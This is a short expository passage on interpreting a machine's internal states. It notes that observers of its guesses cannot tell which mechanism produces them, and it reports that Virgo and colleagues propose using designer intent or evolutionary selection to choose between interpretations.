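An observer who sees only the guesses cannot tell which machine is making them. Opening the machine would settle that question, but if it stores both totals, both interpretations would still be possible. Virgo and colleagues suggest that the observer might then choose between them using evidence from outside the machine, such as what its designer intended or, for an organism, what evolution selected for.
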